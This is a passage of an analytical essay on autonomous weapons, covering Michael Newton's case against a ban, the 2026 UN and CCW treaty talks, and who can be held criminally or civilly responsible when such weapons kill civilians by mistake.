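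In his 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Michael Schmitt argues that existing law already forbids any weapon that can't be used lawfully anywhere. Banning other autonomous weapons on a guess about their future form, he argues, could deprive armies of a way to reduce civilian harm. His argument would hold even if every state complied with a ban, while Anderson and Waxman's argument and Newton's would be much weaker.

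### What a ban would give up

Newton objects that a ban would keep future policymakers from "ever being in position to make informed choices" between people and machines. The benefits he has in mind, such as better distinction and less destructive fighting in cities, are still mostly hopes. But he doesn't need to prove them, because even a fair chance that the weapons will save many civilians is a good reason to keep investigating them.

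In 2018 Human Rights Watch replied that the stakes call for precaution and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to wait. The underlying disagreement is about which mistake would be easier to correct. Newton treats a ban as close to permanent, but the countries that left the landmine treaty had to give only six months' notice. They would have had more trouble if the treaty had also stopped them from learning how to make mines, so his objection is fairly strong against a ban on research and weaker against a ban on use. The temporary moratorium that Heyns proposed in 2013 falls between the two.

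Waiting would also make a ban harder to agree on, because few governments will give up autonomous weapons once their armies have bought thousands of them, trained crews and written war plans around them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want quick action for this reason. Newton makes a similar point about research. He writes that society should state its aims early enough to shape a new technology, so that people don't have to adapt law and custom to weapons already in the field. His advice is meant for engineers, but it is an equally good reason to write rules early.

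### Politics and the campaign

Newton also suggests that the campaign was partly political. Some of its leaders had worked for the landmine treaty, and he thinks the push for a ban sometimes looked like an attempt to punish the United States for drone strikes abroad. Anger about drones very likely helped the campaign win attention. But the source he cites for his suggestion is a news report on drone strikes from October 2011, a year before Human Rights Watch called for a ban. The campaign hadn't started by then, so the report can't be evidence of its motives.

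People with experience of landmine work disagreed about the proposed ban. Anderson had directed Human Rights Watch's arms division before he became a critic of the ban. If politics counts against the campaign, it must also count against the governments that oppose a treaty while developing the weapons.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Newton mostly compares a total ban with no ban. Diplomats now spend much of their time on a third option, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. It would limit the targets of the rest, when and where they could be used, and the situations they could enter. Within those limits, a warship could still use an automatic gun to shoot down approaching missiles, but a drone that searches a town for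 men with rifles would be banned.

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons worked on a milder version. Its provisional draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of weapons that can't comply with the law of armed conflict, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning. The draft repeats the Martens Clause almost word for word.

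Newton could fairly object that the prohibitions mostly repeat what the law already forbids. The practical limits add more, although the draft expresses them as things states "should" do. They would help with cases like the bus of families that reaches a supply depot after an officer has launched her weapon, because the situation is less likely to change unexpectedly if the weapon has five minutes to act instead of forty.

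Newton's premises are weaker against a treaty that stops short of a total ban. States that obeyed it would keep many useful weapons, so a state that cheated would gain less, and research could continue. But the Red Cross proposal would rule out two of the three benefits he hopes for, because both involve machines that hunt people, either fugitive commanders or insurgents in cities. The GGE on LAWS draft might too, since it would have states restrict the weapons to "military objects". Verification would be at least as difficult as under a total ban, because inspectors would have to check a time limit hidden in software.

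### The treaty talks in 2026

Most governments want a treaty or say they do. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Another won 163 supporters in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an announcement by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition behind the campaign. Such resolutions aren't binding, and a government gives up very little by voting for one.

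The CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 member states has a veto. Its expert group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), welcomed the report's definition of the weapons and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version lost its references to design and development, ethics, and predictability and reliability. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays anonymous sources' account that American and Russian diplomats made many of the changes in the last fifteen hours.

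The loss of predictability and reliability should trouble anyone who accepts Newton's argument. He defends only thoroughly tested weapons, and testing is meant to show whether a weapon is predictable and reliable.

Russia's public position was close to Newton's in other ways. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate said that existing law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that the weapons could bring big advantages under the law of armed conflict, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He would leave the methods of human control to each state. Russia has been testing drones against Ukrainian petrol stations, and its use of the argument shows that a government can say existing law is enough without enforcing it. That doesn't make the argument false, and Newton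 isn't responsible for who shares his conclusions.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the week, 98 states supported such rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

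The Geneva talks ended without an agreement to negotiate prohibitions or restrictions on autonomous weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, delegates were looking at a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include both at about two in the morning on the last night of drafting. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the proposal no longer included prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry that still called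 the result "a significant step forward".

Without a treaty, limits may come from the companies that supply the software, and the Pentagon has resisted those too. In 2026 it insisted on "all lawful" use of Anthropic's AI model Claude, while the company wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

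Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. The landmine campaign did this in 1996, after CCW members tightened the rules on mines but wouldn't ban them. Canada invited governments willing to support a ban to Ottawa, and they finished a treaty the next year without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might attract a hundred countries but few of the main manufacturers, as Newton warned. It could still influence some countries that stayed out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but between the 1991 Gulf War and the year Newton wrote, its forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Russia would probably not show the same restraint.

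## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful attack

Newton's essay gives responsibility only a few sentences. According to Newton, people who want a ban see prosecuting bad decisions as an essential part of the law of armed conflict. They argue that nobody can prosecute a machine, and that its programmers and the officials who approved it are too remote from any one attack for a court to convict them. Critics call this an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person is criminally liable. Newton answers that technology may well make obedience to the law "far more regularized".

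The objection was about who is responsible for violations, but that answer only covers how often they happen. A surgeon who loses half as many patients as her colleagues is still liable if she leaves a clamp inside one of them. Newton doesn't argue that preventing deaths matters more than holding trials, though most people in a war zone would probably agree with that. He also sets out no theory of command responsibility for autonomous weapons, which is a strange omission for a man who has spent much of his career on war crimes trials. His other work on commanders gives some idea of what he might accept.

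### Good faith and the remote commander

The 1899 Hague rules forbid armies to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), repeats this wording. During the talks on the Elements of Crimes, some civilian delegates wanted to allow the seizure of civilian property only for "imperative military necessity". Newton, who took part in the talks, thinks this would have built a "doubly high wall" and exposed commanders to later punishment for good-faith judgments. For example, a captain who took over a farmhouse to treat her wounded might be prosecuted years later by someone who thought a nearby barn would have been adequate.

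The two tests are closer than Newton suggests. The old rule already included the word "imperatively", and he notes that Additional Protocol I allows some exceptions for "imperative military necessity". Still, he clearly holds that a court should judge commanders on what they reasonably believed when they acted.

In 2018, Newton defended the commander Jean-Pierre Bemba in court. Bemba led a Congolese political party and its militia, and in October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. The ICC's trial judges found that the troops murdered, raped and pillaged there. The judges heard 77 witnesses and concluded that Bemba's efforts to stop or punish the crimes "patently fell short", as Opinio Juris' *Bemba Acquittal Rests on Erroneous Application of Appellate Review Standard* (2018) recounts. They convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him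 to eighteen years.

The appeal judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) lists Newton among the five lawyers who represented Bemba at the hearing that January. The majority ruled that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges. On the rest, it held that commanders must do what is necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, but needn't take every conceivable measure or do anything beyond their power. A court that convicts must say concretely what the commander should have done. The majority also thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" of troops in a foreign country. According to a passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), judges can't fault a commander who sets up an independent inquiry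 merely because others carried it out badly.

Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use distance as an excuse for shirking their duties. The law professor Diane Marie Amann, in *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* (2019), argues that the judgment goes far toward excusing commanders who stay away from the field. Miles Jackson, writing in the same collection, doubts that the judgment created any special rule for remote commanders, since one judge in the majority and both dissenters rejected the idea. He adds that distance can make some duties easier. A commander far from the front may struggle to secure evidence but find it easier to raise money and political support for an inquiry.

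A lawyer's arguments for a client aren't evidence of what the lawyer believes. Bemba's team told the judges that a commander's motives are irrelevant, for instance, and Newton may or may not agree. But a year after the appeal, he defended the judgment under his own name, alongside Amann and Jackson. He was hardly a neutral commentator, though his argument is consistent with what he had written about good faith in 2015.

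In that comment, Newton criticizes the trial judges for treating the reports Bemba kept receiving from his troops as evidence that he controlled them. He argues that any responsible commander who lends troops to a foreign army stays in touch with them, so this reasoning would give commanders a "perverse" incentive to stop listening. He also denies that Bemba had a legal duty to withdraw his forces. He still thinks command responsibility was the best basis for the charges, and writes that lending troops "in no way relieves senior commanders of their obligations".

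Newton has not applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons, but it is directly relevant to them. Suppose a court could convict an officer who watched a drone's camera and failed to stop an attack, but not an officer who had cut the video link. Armies would then have a reason to cut the link. Anyone who shares Newton's worry about perverse incentives should want the law to treat choosing not to supervise as a failure of command.

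### The colonel and the lorry

A hypothetical case, not taken from Newton, shows where a prosecution would run into trouble. A colonel releases an autonomous drone over a valley to find and destroy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. It will search for three hours, and she can't call it back because of enemy jamming. After ninety minutes it destroys a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes, killing a farmer and his two sons.

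The prosecutor would first try to show that the colonel is directly liable. This would be easy if the colonel knew that there were no launchers in the valley and wanted to terrorise the farmers, because she would have used the drone as a murderer uses a rifle. Someone could also be held responsible for the drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose the station.

Holding her responsible is much harder if she honestly expected the drone to hit only launchers. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for direct liability. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that an honest mistake defeats a war crimes charge even if the mistake was grossly negligent. But Ford, a US Army lawyer, thinks gross negligence can sometimes be enough, although he notes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017)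 that the Rome Statute seems to demand more for crimes such as wilful killing.

Suppose the colonel had read a test report in which the drone mistook pipes for launchers in one trial out of ten. She would have known of a serious risk, but not that civilians were virtually certain to die, which is roughly what Heller means by knowledge. The ICC would probably have to acquit her, but a court applying customary law might convict her, because recklessness is sometimes enough under that law.

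The delay also matters, because the prosecutor must show that the colonel caused the deaths. Ford compares two cases. In the first, a missile destroys a civilian aircraft ten seconds after an operator activates it, and the operator plainly caused the deaths. In the second, someone activates a system in January and it hits a civilian aircraft in April. Here Ford would ask how well the software could tell civilian from military aircraft, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in similar conditions.

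The prosecutor could turn instead to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on command responsibility. It makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but Article 28 was written for human subordinates.

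To decide whether forces were under a commander's control, courts ask whether the commander could prevent or punish their crimes. Ford says that "subordinate" normally means a person, but that a dictionary definition also covers things. He adds that prosecutors may be able to rely on crimes by a military unit without naming the soldiers. But a unit consists of people, who can obey orders and be imprisoned. The colonel can limit the drone's flight in advance, but she can't punish it. Ford accepts that a machine is not a subordinate under the treaties, and Heller reports that nearly all scholars on both sides agree that command responsibility doesn't apply between a human commander and a machine.

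The case fails on the requirement that those forces committed a crime. A war crime requires a guilty mind, and the drone doesn't have one. If none of the people who programmed or operated it had one either, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish. If a technician had deliberately set the drone to treat every lorry as a launcher, Article 28 would apply as usual, and prosecutors wouldn't need to know the technician's name. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Orić* judgment, under which it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group the commander controlled.

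**Knowledge.** Suppose a court treated the drone as a subordinate anyway. Ford would count bad test results as a warning, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal thought a commander should take notice if he learns that his soldiers are violent or have been drinking before a mission. Malik, Nayak and colleagues, writing about cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), are more doubtful. They point out that the same tribunal held in *Blaškić* that knowing of any risk, "however low", is not enough. The ICC's standard is broader, but a very fast machine may give its commander no warning before it does harm. An error rate of one in ten probably ought to have alerted the colonel, but a rate of one in ten thousand probably wouldn't have.

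Under the *Bemba* judgment, a court can't blame the colonel for failing to act once the drone was in the air, because she could no longer do anything. A court could identify a specific step she should have taken before the launch, such as setting a limit of twenty minutes or waiting for a weapon with a link that resists jamming. But launching the drone was her own decision, not a failure to control somebody else, so the prosecutor would have to rely on direct liability, which has a harder mental test.

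A careless colonel would therefore have a good chance of acquittal, and the programmers might have an even better one. Ford cites the researchers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international war crimes case that supported convicting anyone for acts before the armed conflict began, and engineers often finish their work in peacetime. Newton calls the link to programmers "attenuated", which is fair, at least for honest mistakes.

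### Whether the gap is new

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being criminally liable, but he argues that human soldiers do too. A bombardier isn't a war criminal if a sudden wind carries his bombs into a village, nor is a soldier who shoots a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade. This gap in liability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make it larger. Heller finds only one narrow gap specific to autonomous weapons, which arises when someone is guilty but nobody can identify him and his group has no military or civilian superior.

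The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports Newton's view. The crew of a gunship mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined sixteen people but charged none of them with a crime, even though people were involved at every stage of the attack.

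Heller's argument supplies a step missing from Newton's essay. If the responsibility gap exists anyway, what matters is how often a weapon kills someone by mistake, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes would leave fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible. It would also never murder prisoners out of revenge, although a person could still use it to commit murder. This is the best version of Newton's reply, but it depends on error rates that he didn't have in 2015 and that armies still seldom publish.

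A fault in software can also recur in every drone that runs it, whereas other soldiers don't usually repeat one soldier's mistake. Heller would answer that commanders can't plead ignorance once they know that a weapon has gone wrong. That seems right, and it gives courts a practical rule for judging commanders more harshly after a second accident than after the first. But the rule works only if somebody finds out about the first accident. If the colonel's drone explodes on impact and sends back no pictures, her staff may record the farmer's lorry as a destroyed rocket launcher and launch another drone the next morning.

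In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that Heller's comparison of human errors with machine errors makes little sense when people and software increasingly choose targets together. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to attack. One source told journalists that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the wrong person was killed, it's hard to say whether the mistake was the machine's or the officer's. Bo adds that without good figures on how often people get targets wrong, nobody can say that machines do better.

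Bo also thinks the existing gap is a reason to change the law, not to tolerate more gaps like it. She expects courts to look less at whether someone intended the harm and more at whether they ignored a foreseeable risk or failed to supervise the system. This is a prediction, since she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. She also warns against simply blaming the nearest person, as investigators of some air accidents did when they kept holding pilots responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

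Bo is right that an old injustice doesn't excuse a new one, and Heller's answer to the accountability objection accepts the old one too easily. In the Elements of Crimes talks, Newton wanted to protect commanders who acted in good faith on the information reasonably available. His principle leaves room for punishing people for risks they ignored, though this may look like the sort of liability he resisted. A colonel who reads that her drone mistakes pipes for rocket launchers, and sends it over farmland anyway, would have trouble claiming his protection and could be convicted. An officer whose weapon had passed every test probably could not.

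### Payment and discipline

The farmer's widow might get more from a claim against the state than from a trial of the colonel. Ford explains that a state is responsible when its forces breach international law, even if they exceeded their orders, and that it must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation. Malik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cyber weapons. They argue that when a military command fields an autonomous system, its conduct counts as the state's, whoever or whatever carried out the attack.

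This avoids the problem of the missing guilty mind, but the widow would still have to show that the state broke a rule. If the colonel took every feasible precaution and the drone made a mistake that nobody could have expected, the state may not have broken one. Ford also warns that limits on jurisdiction would keep many claims out of the International Court of Justice and national courts.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone by careless driving, for which a court orders compensation rather than prison. Malik and colleagues describe her proposal as an answer to the accountability gap that holds states responsible rather than individuals. The widow would not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

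War torts suit Newton's premises quite well. No officer would go to prison for an honest misjudgment, and a government that had to pay for its drones' mistakes would have a reason to test them properly, as he wants. They fit less well with his ideas about deterrence. He hopes autonomous weapons will frighten militia leaders into obeying the law because the leaders themselves would face the consequences, but a payment from the treasury would not deter a colonel in the same way. The main military powers would also have to agree to pay, and Russia and the United States resisted much weaker commitments in Geneva.

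Laura Dickinson, another American law professor, argues that people overlook administrative accountability, which includes internal investigations and penalties such as a reprimand or the loss of a command. The sixteen people disciplined after Kunduz faced such measures. An army can use them against carelessness that falls well short of a war crime, and investigators can also find faults in a weapon or procedure that a trial of one officer would miss.

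Dickinson's proposal is probably the closest of these to Newton's view, because Newton believes that the law restrains soldiers mainly through their commanders. The proposal would let an army punish the colonel for ignoring the test report without proving that she was a war criminal. But the army would be investigating itself, and Médecins Sans Frontières had good reason to demand an independent inquiry into Kunduz.

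Outside supervision could help. Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of offensive cyber weapons that act without approval of each attack. They examined six such committees, in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice today.
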